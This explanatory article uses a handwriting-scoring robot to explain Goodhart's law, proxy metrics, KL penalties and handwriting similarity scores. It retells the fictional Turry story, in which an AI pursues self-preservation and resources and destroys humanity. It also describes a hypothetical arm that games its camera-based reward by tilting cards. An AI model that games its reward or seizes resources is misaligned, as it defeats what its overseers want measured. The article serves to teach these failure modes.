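# Goodhart's law and proxy metrics in machine learning: a handwriting-similarity score and the skill it stands for

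## What is a proxy metric, and what is the handwriting example?

A proxy metric is something people measure in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and websites use clicks as a proxy for interest. Machine learning relies heavily on proxies because training requires a number to raise, and what a system's makers want (the *target*, written *G* in formulas) is seldom a number. So they pick a *proxy*, written *M*, that usually rises and falls with the target. Goodhart's law is the observation that this link tends to fail once people or machines work to raise the proxy. A *Goodhart effect* is a weakening or reversal of the link that happens in this way.

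Handwriting is a convenient example because anyone who can read can judge a note, and the obvious proxy is easy to describe. That proxy is a *similarity score*, which measures how closely the written image resembles sample images. The example comes from a short story about a robot arm, part of a long essay on superintelligent AI that Tim Urban published in 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why.

### The story of Turry

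Robotica, a fictional company of 15 people, is developing Turry, a simple AI system with an arm that writes notes on small cards. The company hopes to sell Turry to firms that send marketing mail, since people are more likely to open an envelope that looks hand-addressed. Turry practises one message, "We love our customers. ~Robotica", with the sentence in print and the signature in cursive. The engineers have loaded it with thousands of handwriting samples and built an automatic loop in which Turry writes a note, photographs it and compares the photograph with the samples. If the note resembles the samples closely enough, it gets a GOOD rating. Otherwise, it gets a BAD one. Each rating helps Turry improve. Its programmed goal is to produce and test "as many notes as you can" at top speed, and to keep finding ways to become more accurate and efficient.

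Turry's handwriting starts out terrible and looks believable after a couple of weeks. Turry also gets better at learning and devises a way to scan its stored images three times faster. The engineers, worried about competitors, break a safety rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry is turning the planet into paper, pens, solar panels and copies of itself. Mile-high stacks of the same friendly note cover what is left, and Turry sends out probes to do the same elsewhere.

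### Three gaps in one story

Three different mismatches between what Robotica wants and what Turry pursues sit in this plot, and they do very different amounts of work.

One gap is between resemblance and skill. A note can look like the samples and still contain a misspelling, or it can be clear and attractive in a style unlike any of the samples. Robotica's customers want addresses, return addresses and letters, but Turry practises a single message. An arm that had memorised one sequence of pen movements could be rated GOOD every time and still be unable to address an envelope.

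There is also a gap between passing a threshold and writing well. Urban leaves it unclear whether the bar concerns how close the resemblance is or how many samples the note resembles. Either way, a note that scrapes past and a superb one receive the same rating. Once nearly every note passes, the ratings carry almost no information about how to write better. (A bar can also be a safeguard, since it removes the reward for chasing ever closer resemblance.)

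The remaining gap is in quantity. Customers want a limited number of notes, but "as many notes as you can" has no limit. If Robotica replaced the camera and the samples with a perfect judge of handwriting, Turry would write beautifully, but its goal would still favour more paper, more pens and more arms. If the company instead kept the crude camera test and told Turry to stop after 500 notes, the notes might be mediocre, but most of the reason for burying the Earth in them would be gone.

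Capping the number of notes would remove most of the machine's reason to keep working, though perhaps not all of it. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why in a talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, with a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water earns nothing, but a broom that maximises its *expected* score and puts the chance of a full cauldron at 99.9% still gains a little by raising that chance, so it keeps fetching pails in case of a leak. Similarly, a sufficiently resourceful machine with an order for 500 notes might recount them indefinitely. A cap helps only if the system also stops trying at some point.

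Urban's own explanation of the ending, later in the Wait But Why essay, does not rely on the similarity score. He adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so Turry's goal stays fixed as its abilities grow. Pursuing that goal leads to instrumental goals, staying in operation and acquiring resources, which help with almost any final goal. People threaten Turry's continued operation, and their atoms are a useful resource. A fast "takeoff" to superintelligence then lets Turry act on these goals. Urban also identifies a problem with the developers' approach, which is to give early systems a "very simple, reductionist goal" to get them working and expect to revise it for safety later.

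Urban first writes that Turry began as a Friendly AI and turned Unfriendly. Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at MIRI, replied in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) that, in the usual sense of those words, Turry had been Unfriendly all along and merely lacked the power to do harm. Urban comes to much the same view in his essay. So the catastrophe needs an open-ended goal and great power, while the proxy succeeds in the handwriting half of the story, where the engineers raise a similarity score and get better handwriting.

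Urban also describes the goal in different ways. In one place it is to write as many notes as possible, and in another it is to be "good at writing that one note". Mile-high stacks of notes are an achievement under the first goal but at most practice under the second.

Urban introduces the Turry example as "a little story", and it is not evidence about real machines. Readers have complained that it persuades only people who already agree. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), Jeff Kaufman listed Turry beside Bostrom's paperclip-making AI and several others, found them all "kind of silly", and asked for better ones. Muehlhauser objected that most AI programs in 2015 did not pursue goals. That objection is weaker now because developers routinely train language models and agents to earn rewards, although training on a reward does not by itself give a system a goal like Turry's. A story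 can show that a chain of events is coherent, but only measurements on trained systems can establish how often a score and a skill diverge.

### What handwriting skill includes

A reasonable account of the target skill has at least five parts. The writer can produce the right words, write them legibly, match a chosen style, vary each letter slightly between occurrences as a person does, and write words it never practised.

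Even legibility alone has several components. *Handwriting Legibility and Its Relationship to Spelling Ability and Age* rated children's sentences from 1 to 5 on each of letter formation, letter spacing, word spacing and alignment to the line, for a maximum of 20. Speed is separate from legibility. *Motor and cognitive determinants of L2 handwriting fluency and legibility* measured fluency as legible letters per minute and had three examiners score legibility separately. A review, *Revisiting Handwriting Fundamentals Through an Interdisciplinary Framework*, reports that empirical studies find no correlation between fluency and legibility. If that is also true of machines, Robotica could learn little about the quality of its notes from how fast they are produced.

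The components are also separable in machines. Engineers usually check the words and their legibility together with a *text recogniser*, a program that reads the text in an image (optical character recognition, or OCR). They take the *edit distance* between its output and the intended text, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divide it by the length to get a character error rate. This rate does not directly measure style. *DohaScript* (2026), which presents a collection of handwritten Hindi, explicitly declines to treat its error rates as a measure of whether a generator preserved a writer's hand.

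A recogniser's success also doesn't show that writing is human-like. In the tests for *PenGPT* (2026), a model that generates pen strokes, a recogniser read 66.1% of real handwritten words exactly. It read 75.0% of the words from an older type of network, trained on such handwriting, when that network wrote its most likely pen path. When the network instead sampled its strokes at random, which restored variation, the figure fell to 48.6%. Some of that fall probably comes from errors and some from the ordinary irregularity of handwriting. An engineer who cared only about the recogniser's score would choose the more uniform writing.

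A handwriting generator can get better at forming characters while getting worse at reproducing a style. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a generator trained on people's choices between images. Its *glyphs*, the drawn shapes of single characters, became structurally sounder in every style. Two evaluators also scored how well it reproduced each style, and those scores rose for marker and pen but fell for brush and for a style named Etsuzan Tawara. The evaluators agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences in the style scores deserve some caution.

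The same person can write a word in many valid ways, as *Diffusion-Based Ukrainian Handwritten Text Generation with Cross-Domain Style Transfer* (2026) points out, so a similarity score based on comparison with a single real image penalizes legitimate differences.

In the same project, the recogniser's character error rate across 308 writers was 16.5% on words from the training vocabulary and 15.6% on words outside it, so the generator had learned more than a set of memorised words. *FW-GAN* (2025) also varies the writer, which gives four conditions: known or new words, each in the hand of a familiar or an unfamiliar writer. Turry's practice covers a small part of the easiest condition, known words in a familiar hand.

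To assess all these qualities together, researchers ask people to judge the handwriting. In a blind study for *BoundInk* (2026), thirty participants compared samples on style, the joins between characters and spacing. They preferred BoundInk to one rival system in 615 of 789 valid judgements, and could not decide in another 111 cases. *TrInk* (2025) used raters fluent in English to score legibility and stylistic consistency separately, and also measured a recogniser's error rates. Readers' judgements are the closest recordable measure of the target. Automatic scores exist because collecting these judgements is slow and costs money, and because readers disagree.

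### One note, its score and a reader's judgement

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to learn. A machine must write "Thank you for your order" in handwriting that matches a set of samples. Its first attempt gets a similarity score of 0.83, but the last word reads as "older". Its second gets 0.71, with every word right but a slant that the samples don't have. A reader prefers the second note, but the similarity score, which is the proxy, ranks the first higher.

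Researchers call that reversal a misspecified reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's order of preference. The survey also defines a "proxy gap" for each output, which is *G* − *M* in this report's notation. The definition by order is safer for handwriting, because multiplying every similarity score by ten would change the gap even though the notes and their ranking stayed the same.

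*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly outputs are selected or trained for a high score. A machine that writes one note and posts it applies no pressure. With *best-of-n selection*, it writes *n* notes and keeps the one with the highest score, and the pressure grows with *n*. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) defines pressure by how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator, so two systems with the same evaluator can apply different amounts of pressure. It summarises earlier research as showing that the gap between proxy and quality widens as pressure grows. The survey adds that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, which fits Turry's first weeks.

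*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries outputs and shifts towards those that earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone. Turry's GOOD and BAD ratings have the same pass-or-fail form. If the arm learned to tilt its cards so that glare hid the worst letters from the camera, that would be *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that does not serve the target.

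Robotica could also drop the samples and ask people which of two notes they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these choices and then scores new notes by itself, and its score serves as the reward. This brings the proxy closer to readers' judgement, but the model can still be wrong about notes unlike any that people compared.

To limit that risk, engineers often add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. Training then aims for

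$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[M(x)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the system's current pattern of behaviour, π_ref is the pattern it started with, and *D*_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two are. The first term is the average score, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from π_ref. Suppose the starting model closes the loop of its letter "a" half the time, and training pushes that to 90%. The divergence for that choice is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than that.

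The penalty keeps the system's writing close to the kind the reward model learned to judge, where the model's scores are most reliable. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it also limits how much the system can learn. Practice has been shifting away from the penalty, and Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists several 2026 agent-training recipes that omit it. In one of them, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Lambert considers rewards from programs that verify an answer much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. No such program exists for most of what a reader would want from handwriting.

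## What does Goodhart's law say, and how can a score part from its target?

Goodhart's law comes from central banking, where the proxy was a measure of the money supply and the target was low inflation. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to steer inflation by holding a monetary aggregate (cash plus certain kinds of bank deposit) to a chosen path. Charles Goodhart recounts in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control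 purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The observation had weaknesses as evidence. An oil shock and a burst of inflation had disturbed economic relationships of all kinds in 1973 and 1974. A bank that picks the steadiest-looking of several aggregates will also tend to pick one whose record was partly luck, so it should expect that aggregate to become less steady even if nobody reacts to the policy. Comparing targeted and untargeted aggregates gives better evidence. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank discussion paper, describes a comparison that Andersen made in 1985 across a range of developed economies. In each country the targeted aggregate behaved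 differently from the others, which suggests that people did respond to the targeting.

British banks could get around one form of control, a rule that they hold a minimum ratio of liquid assets. A shortage of those assets was supposed to restrain their lending, but Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, points out that banks could "manufacture" the assets they needed. Commercial bills, a tradable form of business borrowing, counted as liquid, while ordinary advances did not. A bank therefore only had to adjust its interest rates until customers preferred to borrow by bill, and its ratio would improve while it kept lending.

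The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two discoveries as independent and Campbell's as the earlier one. Under Campbell's law, the more officials rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school project in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the pupils knew, and lesson time had gone into memorising those answers.

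Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", but that wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an open-science glossary entry, she was writing about examination performance in that passage, and McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Her wider worry was closer to Campbell's, as the article's abstract describes audit as having a life of its own "that jeopardizes the life it audits". In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) adds that audits seem to test academics' performance, but that everyone knows they test how amenable academics are to being audited.

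Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell made different claims. Goodhart's remark is about a correlation that fails under pressure. Strathern's sentence is about a measure that people can no longer learn much from. Campbell adds that the thing people cared about gets worse. Suppose Robotica's early notes range from dreadful to decent, and similarity scores rise with readers' grades. After a year of training, every note is superb and every score lies between 0.96 and 0.97. The correlation has almost vanished because so little variation is left, and the score is useless for choosing between two notes, yet the handwriting is better than ever. A collapsed correlation is therefore not evidence of harm, although popular accounts of the law often treat it as if it were.

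### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that produce Goodhart effects and often operate together. In its basic set-up, a "regulator" (here Robotica) wants a high *G* but can observe only *M*, so it keeps whatever has an *M* above a threshold.

Luck alone produces the mildest effect, which they call *regressional*. The model is

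$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

When Robotica selects notes with a high *M*, it selects for both good writing and errors that raise the score, such as flattering light or a speck of dust that lands where the samples have a dot. Suppose the true quality of notes follows a bell curve centred on 70, and the camera's errors follow a bell curve of the same width centred on zero. A note that scores 90 is 20 points above average. On average, half of those 20 points come from quality and half from error, so the note's expected quality is 80. If Robotica photographs the note again, and the new error is independent of the old one, the score should fall to about 80.

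Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental and say that no inexact metric can avoid it. In this form it is also fairly harmless, because Robotica only overestimates how good its notes are. A note with an expected quality of 80 is still better than a random one at 70, and higher scores still go with better notes.

*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious. The link between score and target holds over the ordinary range of scores but fails beyond it, sometimes because the engineers' model was too simple. Suppose they fit a scoring formula to readers' grades for ordinary notes, in which darker strokes are easier to read, so the score rises in proportion to darkness. Selecting for the highest scores then favours notes so heavily inked that the loops of "a" and "e" fill in. No ordinary note was dark enough to reveal the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with fitting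 a simple curve to data from a narrow range, where the terms it leaves out are too small to notice.

In other cases, the relationship between the score and its target changes at some boundary. Their example is a gauge that under-reads once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarity to the samples may have such a boundary too. Up to a point, a closer match means better-shaped letters. Beyond that point, the arm can get closer only by tracing, which makes every "e" identical and reveals that a machine wrote them. More photographs would average out the camera's noise but would not fix this problem.

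So far Robotica has only chosen among notes. *Causal* Goodhart arises when it intervenes in how they are made. Suppose the company's best writers produced the samples on cream card in blue ink, and the camera compares whole images, including the background. Staff notes on cream card tend to have better handwriting because the good writers get the good stationery. An engineer notices this pattern and loads the arm with cream card and blue ink. The scores rise, but the letters don't change. Skill used to affect the score partly through the stationery, but the engineer now chooses the stationery directly, so it no longer carries any information about skill.

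A text from Lancaster University gives a neater example, in which policy-makers restrict the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the policy would probably achieve little.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two further causal cases. In metric manipulation, somebody sets the score directly, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks. The other case, intervention on a shared cause, is more benign. If Robotica fits the arm with a better pen, the writing and the scores both improve. But differences between pens used to explain part of the correlation between score and quality. Once every note is written with the same good pen, that correlation falls, and the remaining differences in score are a weaker guide to quality.

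*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. If Robotica pays freelance writers a bonus for high-scoring notes, some of them will discover the cream card and use it, knowing that it doesn't improve their handwriting. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they describe as "supposed" history, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their notation, the bounty adds the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked.

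An adversary can also take advantage of a score without being offered any reward for it. Suppose that Robotica chooses pens by the scores of trial notes, and that the camera is partial to dark ink. Its metric is

$$M_R = G_R + X$$

where *G*<sub>R</sub> is how well a pen really writes and *X* is the darkness of its ink, measured from the average. A pen seller cares about profit, *G*<sub>A</sub>, also measured from the average, and submits the pens for which *G*<sub>A</sub> × *X* is largest. That looks like an odd rule, since the product is also large for pale pens that lose money. But Robotica's own selection throws out the pale pens. What remains on the bench is dark and profitable, and by choosing the highest scores Robotica has unknowingly served the seller's goal. Across all pens, profit and darkness need not be related at all.

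A learning system can arrive at the freelancers' kind of trick without having any goals. One example is the arm that tilts its cards so that glare hides its worst letters from the camera. At first the tilt varies at random. On a few attempts the glare happens to cover a botched letter, and the note earns a GOOD. The training rule makes whatever the arm did on those attempts slightly more likely next time. After enough repetitions the arm reliably tilts its cards at an angle that hides its worst letters, and anyone watching would call it cheating. The arm doesn't need to represent a camera, an examiner or a deception for this to happen. Best-of-*n* selection can produce a milder version without any learning, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring of a thousand notes will keep the one with the lucky glare.

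In a talk on school assessment, Alison Wolf observed that people, "unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured". Handwritten cards don't react to being measured, but with enough of them, some will get undeservedly high camera scores by chance, and selecting by score will pick those. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the tilting arm is a case of causal or extremal Goodhart unless it has goals that differ from Robotica's. Whether it has such goals affects what happens after a repair. If Robotica adds a second lamp that removes the glare, the arm will keep tilting its cards until further training changes the habit, whereas a freelancer who wants the bonus will start looking for another trick right away.

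### What is wrong with a proxy?

Philosophers disagree about what makes reliance on proxies objectionable. C. Thi Nguyen's answer is *value capture*, in which a simplified metric replaces and distorts the richer values that people started with. A reader's comment beneath Dan Davies's essay *goodhart as epistemologist* summarises how Nguyen applies this to schools. Institutions can share grades more readily than a detailed picture of a pupil's work, which cannot be passed on, so teachers gradually come to care about grades, even without gaming anything. At Robotica, an example would be an engineer who joined out of a love of penmanship and now goes home happy because the score reached 0.93.

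In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it "not entirely clear what the problem is". All proxies, by definition, leave out part of what people value. People still have good reasons to use them, chiefly that the full value is too complicated to measure. Incompleteness therefore can't be the whole problem, so Neth examines what happens when someone *maximises* an incomplete measure.

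His argument uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has many valuable features that share a limited budget, and the proxy counts only some of them. Suppose the arm has ten seconds per note to divide between shaping the letters and checking the spelling, and the camera scores only shape. Moving a fraction of a second from spelling to shape always raises the score a little, so the score reaches its maximum only when spelling gets no time. The general theorem is that fully maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value.

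Neglecting spelling is not necessarily harmful overall, because the improvement in letter shape might be worth more than the lost spelling. Neth rejects the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to show that neglect leads to overall harm, partly because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point. He argues instead that maximising the score ends up worse than doing nothing if some omitted feature matters enough and starts at a reasonably good level. Robotica's notes would meet this condition if they start out correctly spelled and customers will not accept gibberish, even in attractive handwriting.

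This account suits the tilting arm better than value capture does. It involves only a budget and a search for the highest number, with no deceit, examiner or change in values. Neth also uses it to explain why correlations weaken under pressure. Letter shape and spelling might be correlated across ordinary notes because careful writers attend to both, but the correlation weakens once something trades one for the other. The budget is the weak point, because if the same practice improves both, as it may early in training, the theorem does not apply until they compete for time or network capacity. The theorem also describes only where maximisation ends, and Neth acknowledges that it does not show how soon the damage occurs.

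Neth presents the result as a decision-theoretic explanation of why value capture is often bad. It probably explains only part of what troubles Nguyen. In the model, the true values stay fixed, and the outcome counts as a loss by their standard. The captured engineer, however, sees nothing wrong with a beautifully shaped but misspelt note that scores 0.97. The two diagnoses also lead to different advice. Neth thinks proxies may be acceptable "if you don't optimize too hard", but while a moderate score target would protect the spelling, it would not restore the engineer's interest in penmanship.

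### Does a law this broad explain anything?

Manheim and Garrabrant concede that people have stretched Goodhart's law "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means". In *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan repeats Cat Hicks's complaint that people in the technology industry mostly mean Campbell's law when they cite Goodhart's.

Strathern's wording of the law doesn't specify what a system will do, at what score it will start doing it or how bad the result will be. Even so, TDWI (2026), a publisher for data professionals, makes a typical use of the law when it describes two cases as the law "operating exactly as predicted". In one, a robot that researchers trained to move quickly learned to make itself very tall and fall over. In the other, a simulated racing boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. Nobody could have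 derived either behavior from the law. It isn't even clear that the boat is an instance of Goodhart's original claim, which is about an observed regularity collapsing. Unless somebody had observed that boats with more bonuses tended to finish, there was no such regularity, and the reward was just poorly chosen.

Goodhart's law is false as a universal claim. *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and according to the post, this link held after governments promoted hand-washing by law and in schools. Davies adds the thermostat, which measures and targets the temperature without making temperature a bad measure, and the campaign against smallpox, for which the number of infections was an excellent guide to progress. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi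 describe formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the goal from cases where it does damage.

In the exceptions, the measure is closely tied to the target. Washing hands causes a reduction in disease, so the link holds when people act on it, and smallpox infections are very nearly the target itself. Davies concludes that the law is really about proxies for the hidden internal states of complex systems, and that people who set targets should aim at the thing they care about, even when something else is much easier to measure. He grants that this does not stop cheating, which he regards as a separate and larger problem. For handwriting, the advice is sound but laborious, because it amounts to asking readers about every note.

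The separate mechanisms are more useful than the slogan because they lead to predictions that can be tested. If a note reached the top by luck, its score should drop when Robotica photographs it again. If the stationery raised its score, the advantage should disappear once every note is on the same card. If the effect is extremal, scores should match readers' judgments of middling notes but not of the best ones. If a freelancer is using a trick, it should appear only after the freelancers have worked out how the scoring works.

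Goodhart has since helped to turn one mechanism into arithmetic. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician, who might work for a lender, who fits a prediction formula to honest past data and then publishes it. Future applicants can inflate the figures they report. In the simplest case, inflating a figure by *a* raises an applicant's prediction by β*a*, where β is the formula's weight on that figure, and costs the applicant *ca*²/2. An applicant who weighs the gain against the cost chooses

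$$a^* = \frac{\beta}{c}, \qquad \text{which raises the prediction by} \qquad \beta a^* = \frac{\beta^2}{c}$$

With a weight of 2 and *c* equal to 4, every applicant inflates the figure by half a unit, which makes every prediction 1 too high. The applicants' ranking therefore does not change, and the lender can restore the formula's accuracy by subtracting 1 from each prediction. The regularity has shifted but not collapsed, and the measure is as informative as before.

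The applicants are still worse off. Each bears a cost of β²/2*c*, or 0.5, for an inflation that the lender then cancels. An applicant who stopped inflating would do worse, because the lender would still subtract 1 from their prediction. Campbell's warning about damage to the process is therefore true here, even though Strathern's sentence is false of this lender. The lender's correction depends on knowing the cost of manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik on a setting in which applicants differ from one another and the statistician cannot eliminate the bias.

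## What do handwriting-similarity scores measure, and what do they miss?

Urban does not explain how the camera compares Turry's notes with the samples. Engineers who build real handwriting generators measure resemblance with several formulas, and a different kind of bad writing would score well on each. Three common scores, MSE, SSIM and LPIPS, compare a generated image with one real image of the same words. FID and HWD compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. A recogniser's error rate checks only the words and does not use the samples.

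### Comparing pixels

Mean squared error (MSE) is the simplest of these scores. A program lines up the two images, subtracts one from the other, squares the differences and averages them:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the darkness of pixel *i* in the real image, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is its darkness in the generated one, and *n* is the number of pixels. A lower error means a closer match. Nikolaidou, Retsinas and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking HTG Evaluation* that MSE is sensitive to slight misalignments that a person would consider insignificant.

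Squared pixel error can favour a blurred stroke over a crisp one. Suppose a real stroke is one pixel wide and equally likely to fall in either of two adjacent columns, and the machine has no way to predict which. Ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, and the error is the sum of the squared differences across one row. A crisp stroke has an error of 0 in the right column and 2 in the wrong one, where ink is missing from one pixel and present in another that should be blank. Its expected error is therefore 1. A half-grey smear over both columns is off by 0.5 at each pixel whichever column is right, so its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A blank page always has an error of 1, the same as the crisp stroke's expected error.

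The smear gets the best score. A crisp stroke in the wrong column has an error of 2, which is worse than drawing nothing, although a reader would be perfectly happy with the stroke.

A crisp guess does worse as the stroke's position becomes less certain. If the stroke could be in any of *n* columns, an even smear has an error of 1 − 1/*n*, while a crisp guess has an expected error of 2(1 − 1/*n*). With three columns, the crisp guess averages 1.33, which is worse than the blank page as well as the smear. Turry writes in ink and can't produce grey, so under this score it would do best to leave out any stroke it couldn't place to within three columns.

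*SpiS-GAN* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a handwriting generator, notes that programs that clean up scanned documents tend to leave the edges of the text blurred when they are trained to reduce pixel-level error.

Training on pixel error can also lead a model to write the wrong letters. Mohammed, Bailly and Pellier (2018), in *Handwriting styles*, trained a network to compress images of letters into a few numbers and rebuild the images from them, scoring it only on the rebuilding error. They then used those numbers to specify which letter a second network should write. Letters that looked alike had similar numbers, so the second network confused them and often wrote the wrong one. It did better on the main measure of stroke direction when the researchers gave it the letter's identity directly.

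Structural similarity (SSIM) was an early attempt to do better than raw pixel error. It compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of two images *x* and *y*:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

The μs are the mean brightnesses, the σ²s are the variances, σ<sub>xy</sub> is the covariance, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1. Programs usually compute the score in small windows and average the results.

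In the two-column stroke example, SSIM clearly improves the scoring of a blank window but still favors the smear over a crisp stroke. With a window eight pixels wide, and ignoring the small constants in the formula, a blank window scores about 0. The smear scores 0.6 whichever column is right. A crisp stroke scores 1 in the right column and −0.14 in the wrong one, for an average of 0.43.

SSIM also has a weakness on handwritten cards, which are mostly blank, because two windows of blank paper match perfectly. A machine that left out every comma and the dot on every "i" would lose points in only a few windows. Those omissions may be tolerable in English, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that small accent marks in Vietnamese can completely change a word's meaning.

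Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces pixels with features, the internal responses of a neural network that somebody has already trained to recognise images:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{w_l}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\lVert\phi_l(x)_{h,w}-\phi_l(y)_{h,w}\rVert^2$$

The function φ<sub>l</sub> gives the features at layer *l* of the network, *H<sub>l</sub>* and *W<sub>l</sub>* are the height and width of that layer, and *w<sub>l</sub>* is its weight. A lower value means a closer match. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of ordinary pictures, but Nikolaidou and colleagues consider it unsuitable for handwriting because the networks behind it learned from natural images, with no information about text. A machine could reproduce the ink, stroke width and paper texture and still write "older" for "order". Only one small letter would differ, and the formula has no term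 that gives that letter more weight than a smudge of the same size.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

It is natural to hope that a sufficiently clever distance would stop rewarding the smear. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the problem is more general than that. They studied image restoration, in which a program receives a damaged image and estimates the original. *Distortion* is the average distance between the estimate and the original, by any measure. *Perceptual quality* is how hard it is to tell the program's images from real ones, regardless of whether they match the original. The best possible observer, shown one image, would classify it correctly with probability

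$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})$$

where *d*<sub>TV</sub> is the total variation distance between real and generated images. It is 0 if the two kinds of image occur with identical frequencies and 1 if they never overlap. Applying this formula to the two-column stroke gives the following results.

| What the machine draws | Expected squared error | Best observer's success |
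|---|---|---|
| Half-grey smear | 0.5 | 100% |
| Blank | 1 | 100% |
| Crisp stroke, always on the left | 1 | 75% |
| Crisp stroke, left or right at random | 1 | 50% |

The observer never mistakes the output with the lowest error for handwriting. MSE does not separate the bottom three rows, although one is an empty page and another is indistinguishable from real handwriting.

The general result concerns the best perceptual quality available at a given level of distortion *D*. Write Δ for the chosen distance between two images, and *d* for the difference between real and generated images as groups. Blau and Michaeli define *P*(*D*) as the smallest *d* that any program can achieve while keeping its average distortion at or below *D*,

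$$P(D)=\min\left\{\,d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})\;:\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]\le D\,\right\}$$

and show that *P*(*D*) never rises as *D* increases. At the limit, a program can reduce its distortion only by making its images easier to tell from real ones. This holds for every distance, including SSIM and distances between neural-network features, so long as the input does not fully determine the original. Handwriting meets that condition easily, since a line of text and a few samples do not determine where the writer's pen would have gone.

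They also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. A program that picks at random from the plausible originals, in proportion to their probability, has exactly twice the minimum. In the table, the random crisp stroke has an error of 1, twice the smear's 0.5.

Blau and Michaeli demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. They mixed 54,000 images of digits with 5,400 blank images, added noise, and restored the images in two ways. Minimising squared error gave blurry digits. Choosing the most likely image gave no blur, but more of the answers were blank as the noise increased. This is probably because the blanks were all identical, so although they made up only an eleventh of the collection, the blank image was far more common than any particular digit image. A writing machine that maximised its chance of an exact match would have a similar bias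 towards the most common form, and would never produce the others.

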